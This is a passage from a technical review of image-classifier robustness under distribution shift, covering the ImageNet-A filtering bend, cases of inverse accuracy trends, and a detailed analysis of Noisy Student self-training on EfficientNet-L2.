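Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. For the released files, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.56 for brightness and 0.55 for saturation, but only 0.04 for impulse noise. Yet training ResNet-50s with altered brightness or saturation barely changed their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which was about −0.3, compared with −0.4 for the ordinary version.

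The correlation of 0.24 probably understates the connection. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varies by only two or three points across all the networks, and much of that variation is scatter that standard networks also show, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else. Correlations were higher on test sets where networks depart further from the trend, at 0.61 and 0.52 for the anchor frames of the two video sets. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Gains on corruptions can therefore carry over to some natural shifts, but a tester has to measure each shift separately.

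Correlations of this kind also depend on which networks a study includes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.65 between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions in a set of networks similar to one used in earlier work. Across a much broader set, the correlation was not significant (p = 0.84).

### The bend on ImageNet-A

Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against clean accuracy on the same 200 classes and found that the relationship bends sharply at ResNet-50's clean accuracy rather than following a single line. Networks below that level score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above it, each additional percentage point of clean accuracy comes with a gain of at least 8 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

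The filtering explains both parts of the curve. Imagine 1,000 candidate photographs, of which the filter network classifies 900 correctly. The filter deletes those 900 and leaves 100, on which the filter network scores zero. Suppose also that a stronger network always gets right everything that a weaker one does. A weaker network, with 850 correct answers, then also scores zero, because all 850 photographs are gone. A stronger network with 910 correct answers gets 10 of the remaining 100, so one extra point on the candidates becomes 10 points on the filtered set. If a₀ is the filter network's accuracy on the candidates and a is another network's,

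accuracy on the filtered set = 0 if a ≤ a₀

accuracy on the filtered set = (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀) if a > a₀.

The slope above the bend is 1 / (1 − a₀), which is 10 for a₀ = 0.9 and 8 for a₀ = 0.875. This matches the observed slope only roughly, because clean accuracy is measured on validation images rather than the candidate photographs, and because the errors of real networks don't nest so neatly. If their errors were independent of the filter network's, filtering would not affect their accuracy and there would be no bend. The bend is therefore further evidence that networks trained on ImageNet share many errors.

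Below the bend, ImageNet-A scores are always near zero, and clean accuracy is no use for predicting how models rank. Above it, small differences in clean accuracy correspond to large differences on ImageNet-A, so a method that adds 8 points on ImageNet-A may only have added one point of clean accuracy on the 200 classes. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50 to calculate effective robustness. With this correction, they found no correlation between robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-A, and methods meant to make ResNet-50 more robust had little effect on ImageNet-A.

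They also conclude that adversarial filtration does not necessarily produce a harder test, since later networks closed the gap on ImageNet-A much faster than on unfiltered sets. Something similar happened with Swag, a filtered test of everyday reasoning about text. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, compared with 85% for a human expert, and two months later a new model reached 86%.

### When a straight line should appear

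Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the trend. Its data are points in d-dimensional space from two equally common classes. One class is centred at μ and the other at −μ, and both have the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier assigns each point to a class by its position along a unit vector θ. The classifier's clean accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

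The shift moves the centre to αμ + κΔ and changes the spread to γσ. Here α, κ and γ are fixed numbers and Δ is a random direction of length 1. The new accuracy is Φ( (α θ·μ + κ θ·Δ) / (γσ) ). Applying the inverse of Φ, called the probit, to both accuracies gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + κ θ·Δ / (γσ).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. (The probit scale is very similar to the logit scale.) The second term differs between classifiers, but in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so θ·Δ is close to zero. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the departure from the line is no larger than

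(κ / γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

With d = 100,000, κ = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.004, too small to see on a graph. If α = 0.7, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy scores 81.5% after the shift, and one with 80% scores 72.2%.

Under the model, the line should fail to hold if an adversary chooses Δ after seeing the classifiers, so that θ·Δ is no longer close to zero. ImageNet-A is a partial example, because its photographs were selected using a particular network. A classifier may also lie above the line if it has trained on extra data containing information about Δ.

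A third case is a shift that changes how the data vary in different directions. Pixel values in real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while ordinary Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction. Miller and colleagues tested whether this mismatch weakens the linear relationship between accuracy on clean and noisy images by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images. The R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good support for the explanation for this one corruption, but the model behind it is too simple to predict which natural shifts will produce a linear relationship.

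### Cases where higher accuracy goes with worse results

On some datasets, the classifiers that do best on familiar data do worst after a shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a classifier must detect tumours. The shifted test images come from a hospital not in the training set. Miller and colleagues had already found no clear trend on this dataset. Networks with about 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on images from the new one.

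Teney and colleagues took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the retrained classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The differences in accuracy on familiar hospitals were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These covered a wider range of accuracy and made the decline obvious. The researchers also found inverse patterns, to some extent, on four of five other datasets.

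They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten groups, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Researchers who discard models with lower accuracy on familiar data cannot find out that some of them do better on other data.

Inverse patterns arise when a model uses a feature that helps on familiar data but misleads after the shift, such as the green pasture behind a cow. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding one such feature can reduce the error on familiar data and increase it on shifted data. They expect this to be more likely for larger shifts. They consider ImageNetV2 a mild shift, where models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. They do not know how common inverse patterns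 are.

Wrong labels can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With correct labels, accuracy on familiar and shifted images rose together. When the researchers gave images wrong labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised every label, the relationship became negative. When they stopped training earlier or limited the networks in other ways, the relationship stayed positive but was weaker. In an experiment with coloured digits, the relationship was also positive at low rates of wrong labels and negative at high rates.

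In these experiments, the reversal required memorised errors as well as misleading features. In a simulation with wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. ImageNet has many doubtful labels, but far fewer than half of them are wrong, and the trend on ImageNetV2 shows no sign of a reversal.

More recently, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied cases in which the link between the source of the data and the label changes after training. Accuracy on the worst-served group before the shift did not strongly predict accuracy on that group afterwards. This negative result is less informative because the comparison used only five runs with different random seeds, which is few for detecting a trend.

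Users therefore benefit from keeping some shifted images for choosing between models, especially when the shift is large or the background may reveal the label.

### Networks with different training images

Effective robustness relies on clean accuracy to measure how well a network does on images like those it trained on. Accuracy on ImageNet's validation set measures this for networks trained on ImageNet, but not for networks trained on other collections. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this matters by comparing networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test.

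The YFCC networks were mostly above the ImageNet networks' line when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, so they appeared more robust. Shi and colleagues then made a second test set from YFCC by matching captions to class names. The ImageNet networks appeared more robust when accuracy on this set was on the horizontal axis instead. Each group did poorly on the test set from the other group's training source, which lowered its expected score and raised its effective robustness.

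Their solution is to predict the shifted accuracy from both accuracies at once. If x is accuracy on the first reference set and y on the second, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

This fit uses a plane instead of a line. For networks trained on 15 million LAION images, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 6.0 points with the line to 0.0 with the plane. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98. CLIP's position far above the ImageNet trend may therefore reflect its training images more than its learning method.

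Web pictures can be useful even when the value on the plane is near zero. The LAION networks classified renditions and sketches better than ImageNet networks with the same clean accuracy, and that helps anyone who needs this ability, whatever its cause. The plane helps determine whether a training method makes networks more robust than one would expect from their training images.

The approach requires a test set that matches each training collection, so it does not work directly for networks trained on private images, such as EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student Training. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A because its filtering disturbs the trend.

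## Self-training on a large pool of unlabelled images

Xie and colleagues developed Noisy Student Training, which combines ImageNet's labelled images with unlabelled photographs from Google's JFT collection. The method adds noise to the student's training and requires the student to be at least as large as the teacher. It raised EfficientNet-L2's clean accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4%. A network trained on 3.5 billion hashtagged Instagram pictures held the previous record of 86.4%.

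### The procedure and its loss

1. Train a teacher on the labelled images.
2. Switch off the teacher's noise and use it to predict a pseudo-label for each unlabelled image, without distorting the image.
3. Train a student of equal or larger size on both sets of images, with noise.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

A pseudo-label can be a full list of 1,000 probabilities, so the loss needs a more general form than the one for human labels. For a target q and a prediction p, the cross-entropy is

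ℓ(q, p) = −(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + … + q₁₀₀₀ ln p₁₀₀₀).

For a human label, q is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, which gives the ordinary training loss. Let x₁ to xₙ be the labelled images with labels yᵢ, and u₁ to uₘ the unlabelled images with pseudo-labels ỹⱼ. The student S, with its noise switched on, minimises

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, S(xᵢ)) + (1/m) × Σ ℓ(ỹⱼ, S(uⱼ)).

This formula gives the two sets equal weight. In the experiments, however, Xie and colleagues put labelled and unlabelled images in the same batch and averaged the loss over all of them. With 14 unlabelled images for each labelled one, pseudo-labelled images get 14/15 of the weight, or about 93%. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between these weightings.

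### Selecting and balancing the images

Xie and colleagues first removed any ImageNet validation images from JFT. Many of the remaining photographs showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they classified the collection with EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of eight networks numbered B0 to B7, and kept photographs with a confidence above 0.3. For each class, they took at most the 130,000 most confident photographs, and if there were fewer, they duplicated some at random to reach 130,000. This gave 130 million images, of which 81 million were unique. EfficientNet-B0 only selected the images, and the teacher supplied the pseudo-labels used in training.

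Balancing the classes helped the small EfficientNet-B0 slightly, raising its accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9%, but made no difference to B3. EfficientNet-B4, a medium-sized network, gained little from using more than 8.1 million unlabelled images. It scored 83.2% without unlabelled images, 83.4% with about a million, 83.9% with 8.1 million and 84.0% with all 130 million. Xie and colleagues suggest that a larger network might benefit more from the full pool, but they ran this comparison only on B4.

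### Soft and hard pseudo-labels

A soft pseudo-label keeps all the teacher's probabilities, while a hard one gives the top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. If the teacher assigns a photograph 0.35 for "wolf" and 0.30 for "husky", the hard label assigns 1 to "wolf" and 0 to "husky".

Xie and colleagues compared hard and soft labels by sorting JFT images by confidence and training EfficientNet-B0 students on 1.3 million images from each band, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1.0. Both kinds of label helped when confidence was high. When it was low, hard labels could make the student worse than one trained without unlabelled images, but soft labels did not. The 0.3 confidence threshold therefore probably matters most for hard labels. Xie and colleagues did not tune it extensively and reported that the method was not sensitive to it.

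Their main results use soft labels, although hard labels worked as well or slightly better with a larger teacher. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), a theoretical study, found that the best labels for a student were more extreme than the original model's probabilities. That would put the ideal somewhere between soft and hard, but the theory covers only linear models.

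### Noise, network size and joint training

Three methods add noise to the student's training. RandAugment applies two randomly chosen edits to each image, such as a rotation, a shear or a change of contrast. Dropout sets a random half of the values in the final layer to zero. Stochastic depth skips layers at random, the last one 20% of the time and earlier ones less often.

Because the teacher labels clean images, RandAugment trains the student to predict the same label for a distorted image as the teacher gave the original. Dropout and stochastic depth disable parts of the student during training. Both are switched off in the teacher, which then behaves like an average of many smaller networks, so the student has to match that average with parts of its own network disabled.

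Although the method calls for a student at least as large as its teacher, most of a larger student's advantage came from its size. With EfficientNet-B0 as the teacher, a B0 student reached 77.9% accuracy and a B1 student 79.5%, but B1 scored 79.2% when trained on labelled images alone. With a B1 teacher, it scored 79.9%. A student of fixed size does better with a stronger teacher, even one larger than itself. When Xie and colleagues used their final EfficientNet-L2 as the teacher for B0 to B7, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points compared with using a teacher of the student's own size.

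Training on labelled and pseudo-labelled images together worked better than training on pseudo-labels first and then fine-tuning on true labels. EfficientNet-B3 reached 82.1% with joint training and 81.7% with the two-stage version, the same as it reached without unlabelled images.

Joint training requires a choice of batch ratio, the number of unlabelled images per labelled image. At 1:1, 350 passes through ImageNet cover the 130 million unlabelled images only about 3.5 times. Raising the ratio to 3:1 made no difference to EfficientNet-B4, but the larger L2 student beat its 87.0% teacher only at 3:1, scoring 87.4% compared with 86.7% at 1:1.

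Xie and colleagues also trained each student from scratch. An EfficientNet-B7 student that started from its teacher's parameters stayed at the teacher's accuracy of 86.4%, while one trained from scratch reached 86.9%.

### Three rounds and their cost

The first teacher for the record model was an EfficientNet-B7 trained on labelled images.

| Round | Teacher | Student | Batch ratio | Student's clean accuracy (%) |
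|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-L2 | 14:1 | 87.6 |
| 2 | L2 from round 1 | EfficientNet-L2 | 14:1 | 88.1 |
| 3 | L2 from round 2 | EfficientNet-L2 | 28:1 | 88.4 |

The third round changed both the teacher and the batch ratio, so its 0.3-point gain cannot be attributed to repetition alone. A single round with a teacher and student of the same size improved models B0 through B7 by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

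Xie and colleagues report that EfficientNet-L2 takes about five times as long to train as B7. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) lists 172.6 billion operations per image for L2 and 38.4 billion for B7, a ratio of 4.5. In its speed measurements, L2 was only about three times slower.

Training L2 at a ratio of 14:1 took six days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or about 12,300 core-days. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) gives the same figure for training Noisy Student, so that figure appears to cover only one of the three rounds. If training time is proportional to the number of images processed, the third round took almost twice as long as either of the others, and the three together took roughly 48,000 core-days.

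### How a student can outperform its teacher

It is not obvious why a student should become better than the teacher whose labels it copies. For a soft pseudo-label q, the loss splits into two parts:

ℓ(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the pseudo-label q, which does not depend on the student. KL(q‖p) measures how far the student's prediction p is from q and is zero when they are equal. A student that exactly reproduces its teacher can therefore learn nothing more from the pseudo-labels.

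Xie and colleagues hypothesised that noise keeps the student from becoming a copy of the teacher. They tested this by removing the student's noise on unlabelled images only, using EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
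| Noisy Student Training | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Student without augmentation, dropout or stochastic depth | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Noise on the teacher too | 83.7 | 84.4 |

The experiments in the first column used simple shifts and mirroring instead of RandAugment, so the two columns are not directly comparable. With 130 million images, removing the noise reduced the gain from 1.1 points to 0.3. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.3 to the randomness of the training process. The noise they kept on labelled images may also have contributed, and a difference this small could be partly chance.

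"Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification" also considers whether noise helps only by stopping the student from memorising the pseudo-labels. It rejects this explanation for the large pool because removing the noise only slightly lowered the training loss on unlabelled images, which suggests that the student had not memorised the pseudo-labels.

Noise explains why the student differs from the teacher, but not why it gets closer to the truth. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, offer an explanation based on similar images. Two images are neighbours if small changes or augmentations can turn both into the same picture. For a set V of images from one class, let N(V) be V together with all its neighbours. The class has the expansion property if, for every sufficiently small V,

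P(N(V)) ≥ min( c × P(V), 1 ), with c greater than 1,

where P is the share of the class that a set contains. Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of dog photographs and c is 3. The mislabelled photographs and their neighbours then make up at least 30% of all dog photographs, so at least 20% are correctly labelled neighbours of mislabelled ones. A student that has to give neighbours the same answer cannot fit both groups. It contradicts fewer pseudo-labels if it calls them all dogs.

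Wei and colleagues prove that such a student corrects wrong pseudo-labels, provided that images from different classes are rarely neighbours. They check the expansion property on pictures from an image generator, not on photographs like those in JFT. The argument fits the noise experiment well, since RandAugment makes the student consistent across altered images. It also implies that if the teacher mislabels a whole group of similar photographs, few correctly labelled neighbours remain to correct them.

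Other theories rely on differences between the two networks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds conditions under which a larger student is more likely to surpass its teacher. Size cannot explain the B5 result, however, because teacher and student had the same design. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for a simple linear model that a student can make up for a teacher with too little regularisation, which restrains a model from fitting the quirks of its training data.

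These ablations all measure clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested only EfficientNet-L2 on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, with and without the complete method, so the ablations do not show whether noise, pool size or repetition affects robustness.

### The earlier billion-scale method

A few months earlier, a Facebook team had used a similar approach in *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues, 2019). They trained a teacher on ImageNet and ran it on about 90 million Flickr photographs from YFCC100M. For each class, they ranked the photographs and kept the top 16,000, and one photograph could count for up to ten classes. They trained the student first on these images with hard labels and then on ImageNet's true labels.

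A ResNet-50 student with a much larger teacher beat ordinary training only after the last stage. It scored 75.9% before that stage and 79.1% after it, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training. Yalniz and colleagues kept the two stages separate because joint training would have required a lot of computation to find the right mixture of images. Joint training did better in Xie and colleagues' comparison, but they tested only four small EfficientNets.

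With ResNet-50 as both teacher and student, Yalniz and colleagues improved accuracy by 1.2 points, from 76.4% to 77.6%. Noisy Student Training improved the same network by 1.3 points, from 77.6% to 78.9%. The starting points and image pools differ, but the similar gains suggest that self-training can work without strong noise. Hard labels differ from the teacher's probabilities, so training on them would change even an exact copy of the teacher. Training on the true labels at the end can then correct some errors.

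Yalniz and colleagues are better known for a ResNet-50 that reached 81.2%. Its teacher had first learned from Instagram hashtags, and the student's images came from a billion pictures with relevant hashtags. Xie and colleagues write that self-training raised ResNet-50 from 76.4% to 81.2%, but with a teacher trained only on ImageNet, it reached 79.1%. The public release, PyTorch's *Semi-supervised and semi-weakly supervised ImageNet Models*, uses "semi-supervised" for models trained with YFCC100M and "semi-weakly supervised" for those trained with the hashtagged pictures.

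Yalniz and colleagues also used the hashtagged pictures to compare ways of selecting images. They drew three sets of 8 million and trained a ResNet-50 on each. Random selection by hashtag gave 76.8% accuracy. Selection by the teacher's ranking gave 78.4% when class sizes were very unequal and 79.2% when they were equal. The teacher's ranking therefore improved accuracy more than balancing the classes did.

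### Results with public photographs

JFT is private, so Xie and colleagues repeated part of their work with YFCC100M. The same filtering left 34 million photographs, which they duplicated to bring the total to 130 million. They used a teacher and student of the same size and ran only one round of self-training. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent for four of the eight networks.

| Network | Labelled images only | With YFCC100M | With JFT |
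|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 |

Most of the gain does not depend on the private collection. The published 79.9% for EfficientNet-B0 with YFCC100M is probably a misprint, because both of its scores are identical to B1's. The experiment measured only clean accuracy. It did not include EfficientNet-L2 or repeated rounds, so it does not reproduce the 88.4%.

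### What later work kept and dropped

Noisy Student Training keeps the teacher fixed during each round, so the teacher's mistakes stay in the pseudo-labels for the whole round. Researchers changed this part of the method first. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) updates the teacher throughout training. After the student takes one training step on a batch of pseudo-labels, the researchers measure its loss on labelled images and adjust the teacher so that its pseudo-labels would have led to a lower loss.

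Meta Pseudo Labels raised EfficientNet-L2's ImageNet accuracy to 90.2% with the same 130 million JFT images. Pham and colleagues kept RandAugment but used hard labels. They trained the student on pseudo-labels alone, rather than jointly with true labels, and then briefly fine-tuned it on true labels. Training took 11 days on 2,048 cores. A version that needed less compute, with EfficientNet-B7 and YFCC100M, reached 86.9%, compared with 86.2% for Noisy Student Training on the same public collection.

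*Depth Anything* (2024) supports the importance of noise in a different task. It describes a network that estimates the distance of everything in a photograph, trained on 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images. Adding pseudo-labels alone did not improve the network. The paper suggests this was because the teacher and student had the same design and the same earlier training, so they tended to make the same errors. Pseudo-labels helped once the student's images were altered with strong colour changes, blur and CutMix. The project still gave the teacher clean images, trained the student on labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, and started with a newly initialised student.

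Its successor, *Depth Anything V2* (2024), dropped joint training. The labelled images in V2 were computer-generated, and smaller student networks performed slightly better when trained without them.

Networks already trained on huge collections start out stronger and leave less room for improvement. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two such networks, CLIP and DINOv2 (which was trained on images without labels), on six tasks with few labelled examples. Fine-tuning a small part of the network on the labelled images alone often worked as well as established methods that also used unlabelled images.

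Plain self-training sometimes made models much worse. On SUN397, a set of photographs in 397 classes, it lowered the score of one version of CLIP from 60.7% to 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues then combined the hard labels of several differently trained networks, which raised the score to 67.2%. They averaged the networks' votes instead of their probabilities because some networks were more confident than others. They also dropped the confidence threshold and the repeated rounds.

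Researchers still use Noisy Student Training in 2026, for instance to adapt medical software to images from unfamiliar sources. *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026) applies it with hard pseudo-labels to photographs of the back of the eye. According to the study, giving every pseudo-label equal weight makes the student reproduce the teacher's errors, because the teacher is least reliable on the unfamiliar images that the student most needs to learn from.

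### How the procedure goes wrong

A student should be compared with the same network trained only on labelled images with the same augmentation, because it can be more accurate than its teacher and still be worse than that baseline. When Yalniz and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 70.6% accuracy to teach a ResNet-50, the student reached 75.7%, which was 5.1 points better than its teacher but 0.7 points worse than a ResNet-50 trained without unlabelled images.

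| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The teacher is too weak | The student beats the teacher but not the same network trained on labelled images alone |
| The teacher makes systematic errors | Teacher and student fail on the same kinds of image, and further rounds do not help |
| The student has too little noise | The student's accuracy stays close to the teacher's |
| The teacher has noise when it labels images | The student improves less than with a noise-free teacher |
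| Hard labels on unrelated images | Accuracy falls when low-confidence images are added, but not with soft labels |
| Too many images per class | Accuracy rises and then falls as the selection grows |
| Too few passes through the unlabelled images | A large student does worse than its teacher and improves with a higher batch ratio |
| The student starts from the teacher's parameters | Accuracy stops rising at the teacher's level |
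| The pool contains test images | Accuracy rises on that test but not on newly collected images |

Systematic errors are hard to detect from a single score. Pham and colleagues illustrated such errors with 2,000 points in two crescent-shaped groups, only six of them labelled. The first classifier drew the boundary in the wrong place, and a student trained on its pseudo-labels misclassified half the points. In *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026), a project to locate sea animals in pictures, a student found more animals than before but outlined them less precisely. Some validation scores improved but stricter ones showed the loss of precision, and the final system did not use a student.

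Adding more pseudo-labelled images can also reduce accuracy. Yalniz and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 student's accuracy rose up to about 8,000 images per class, stayed stable until 32,000 and then fell, because lower-ranked images were more often mislabelled. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows in a simplified setting that a student can also get worse with longer training, after correcting its teacher's errors early on. Tracking accuracy on a separate set of labelled images would reveal this decline.

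Any large collection of web images may contain test images. Yalniz and colleagues looked for them by comparing the internal features of YFCC100M photographs with those of ImageNet's validation images. They inspected the closest pairs by eye and removed the 5,000 top-ranked photographs.

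## Whether self-training caused the gain in robustness

Xie and colleagues report that Noisy Student Training raised the best ImageNet-A accuracy from 61.0% to 83.7%, lowered the best mCE on ImageNet-C from 45.7 to 28.3, and lowered the best mFR on ImageNet-P from 27.8 to 12.2. But each comparison is between two different networks. The earlier results come from ResNeXt-101 WSL, which has 829 million parameters and learned from hashtagged Instagram pictures. The new ones come from EfficientNet-L2, which is smaller and has a different design. On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, EfficientNet-L2 also classified 299-pixel images, which are easier than the 224-pixel images that ResNeXt-101 WSL classified.

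### EfficientNet-L2 with and without self-training

Xie and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-L2 after ordinary training on ImageNet's labelled images, which allows a comparison between models with the same design and image size. The last column of the table gives the proportional reduction in errors, or in label changes for ImageNet-P. For example, clean error fell by 2.9 points, from 14.5% to 11.6%, which is a 20% reduction.

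| Test | Without self-training | With self-training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% | 20% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% | 68% |
| ImageNet-C mCE, 224 pixels | 47.5 | 30.0 | 37% |
| ImageNet-C mCE, 299 pixels | 42.5 | 28.3 | 33% |
| ImageNet-P mFR, 224 pixels | 27.2 | 14.2 | 48% |
| ImageNet-P mFR, 299 pixels | 23.7 | 12.2 | 49% |

The headline gain of 22.7 points on ImageNet-A understates the effect of self-training, which added 34.1 points, because EfficientNet-L2 without self-training did worse than ResNeXt-101 WSL. On ImageNet-P, the headline fall of 15.6 in mFR overstates the effect, which was 13.0 at 224 pixels. On ImageNet-C, the headline gain of 17.4 is close to the like-for-like gain of 17.5 because the effects of changing the network and the image size almost cancel out.

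The network with 88.4% clean accuracy was trained on larger images in a short final stage. Xie and colleagues skipped this stage for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P because it worsened those scores, so the networks they tested there may have had a slightly different clean accuracy. They report only one score per network, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Self-training helped much less against attacks. Under a ten-step attack, accuracy rose from 1.1% to 4.4%, so the attack still succeeded nearly every time.

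The complete procedure therefore made EfficientNet-L2 more robust. But the network also became more accurate on ordinary images, and it was trained on a far larger and more varied set of images. Either change could have produced much of the gain without any special benefit from pseudo-labels or noise.

### How much higher clean accuracy explains

On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy explains nearly all of the self-trained EfficientNet-L2's gain. Taori and colleagues measured its effective robustness as 1.1 points: it scored about 80.8%, while the trend among standard networks predicts 79.7% for its clean accuracy. Standard networks themselves deviate from this trend by up to a point. The prediction is also an extrapolation, because no standard network had a clean accuracy above 84.7%.

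Taori and colleagues did not test EfficientNet-L2 without self-training, so their figure does not separate the effect of self-training from that of the network. Two smaller EfficientNets trained with RandAugment, B5 and B7, were only 0.1 points above the trend. If the same was true of L2, self-training added about one point.

The two video tests, which score the worst of several similar frames, give a stronger result. The self-trained network's effective robustness was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust. The 2.4 points are about the size of the sampling uncertainty on that test, but the 7.4 points are well beyond it.

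The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the rise in clean accuracy alone would lower mCE on ImageNet-C and mFR on ImageNet-P. From ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-L2 without self-training, clean accuracy rises by 9.4 points, mCE falls by 29.2 and mFR falls by 30.8. If mCE and mFR kept falling at the same rates above 85.5% clean accuracy, the further 2.9 points gained with self-training would lower mCE by about 9.0 and mFR by about 9.5. The actual reductions were 17.5 and 13.0.

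On this estimate, higher clean accuracy accounts for about half of the gain on ImageNet-C and almost three quarters of the gain on ImageNet-P. The line is based on only two networks, which also differ in size and augmentation. Extending it probably overstates the effect of accuracy on ImageNet-P, because flip rates cannot fall below zero and the curve must flatten. If each point of clean accuracy instead lowered the mFR by a constant percentage, the expected reduction would be 5.7.

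Two other comparisons suggest that stability improved more than accuracy. ResNeXt-101 WSL and EfficientNet-L2 without self-training have almost the same clean accuracy (85.4% and 85.5%) and almost the same mFR (27.8 and 27.2), although their designs and training images differ greatly. Self-training halved the mFR of EfficientNet-L2. On the ImageNet-P images, its accuracy at 224 pixels rose from 80.4% to 85.2%, so errors fell by 24%, while the flip rate fell by 48%.

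### The bend in ImageNet-A

The trend bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Above that level, each additional point of clean accuracy on the 200 ImageNet-A classes goes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. If self-training raised clean accuracy on those classes by 2.9 points, as it did on all 1,000, the trend would predict at least 23 of the 34 points gained on ImageNet-A.

The simple model of filtering described earlier gives another estimate. If a is a network's accuracy on the candidate photographs and a₀ is the filter network's, the error on the filtered set is

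1 − (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀) = (1 − a) / (1 − a₀).

The denominator is the same for every network, so filtering enlarges a method's gain in percentage points but does not change the proportion of errors it removes. A method that removes 20% of the errors on the candidates also removes 20% on the filtered set. That reduction would have raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 49.6% to 59.7%, far below the 83.7% it reached.

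However, 20% is too low, because some of the clean errors come from wrong or ambiguous labels, which greater robustness would not fix. The best later networks reached about 91% accuracy with the same labels, so at most about 9 points of error are unavoidable. Subtracting all 9 leaves avoidable errors of 5.5% before self-training and 2.6% after it, a reduction of 53%. ImageNet-A accuracy would then have risen to about 76%.

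Under this model, higher clean accuracy combined with the filter could therefore explain 10 to 27 of the 34 points. The rest may reflect a real improvement on unusual photographs or the model's simplifications. Knowing the clean accuracy of both versions of EfficientNet-L2 on the 200 classes would narrow the range.

### The overlap between RandAugment and the tests

Some of RandAugment's edits resemble the changes made to the test images. It changes brightness, contrast and sharpness, and ImageNet-C includes brightness, contrast and several blurs. It also shifts and rotates images, as ImageNet-P does.

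The choice of augmentation can greatly affect accuracy on corrupted images. Taori and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B7 averaged 62.8% on these images with AutoAugment and 69.1% with RandAugment, although its clean accuracy differed by only 0.4 points. For EfficientNet-B5, the difference on corrupted images was about one point.

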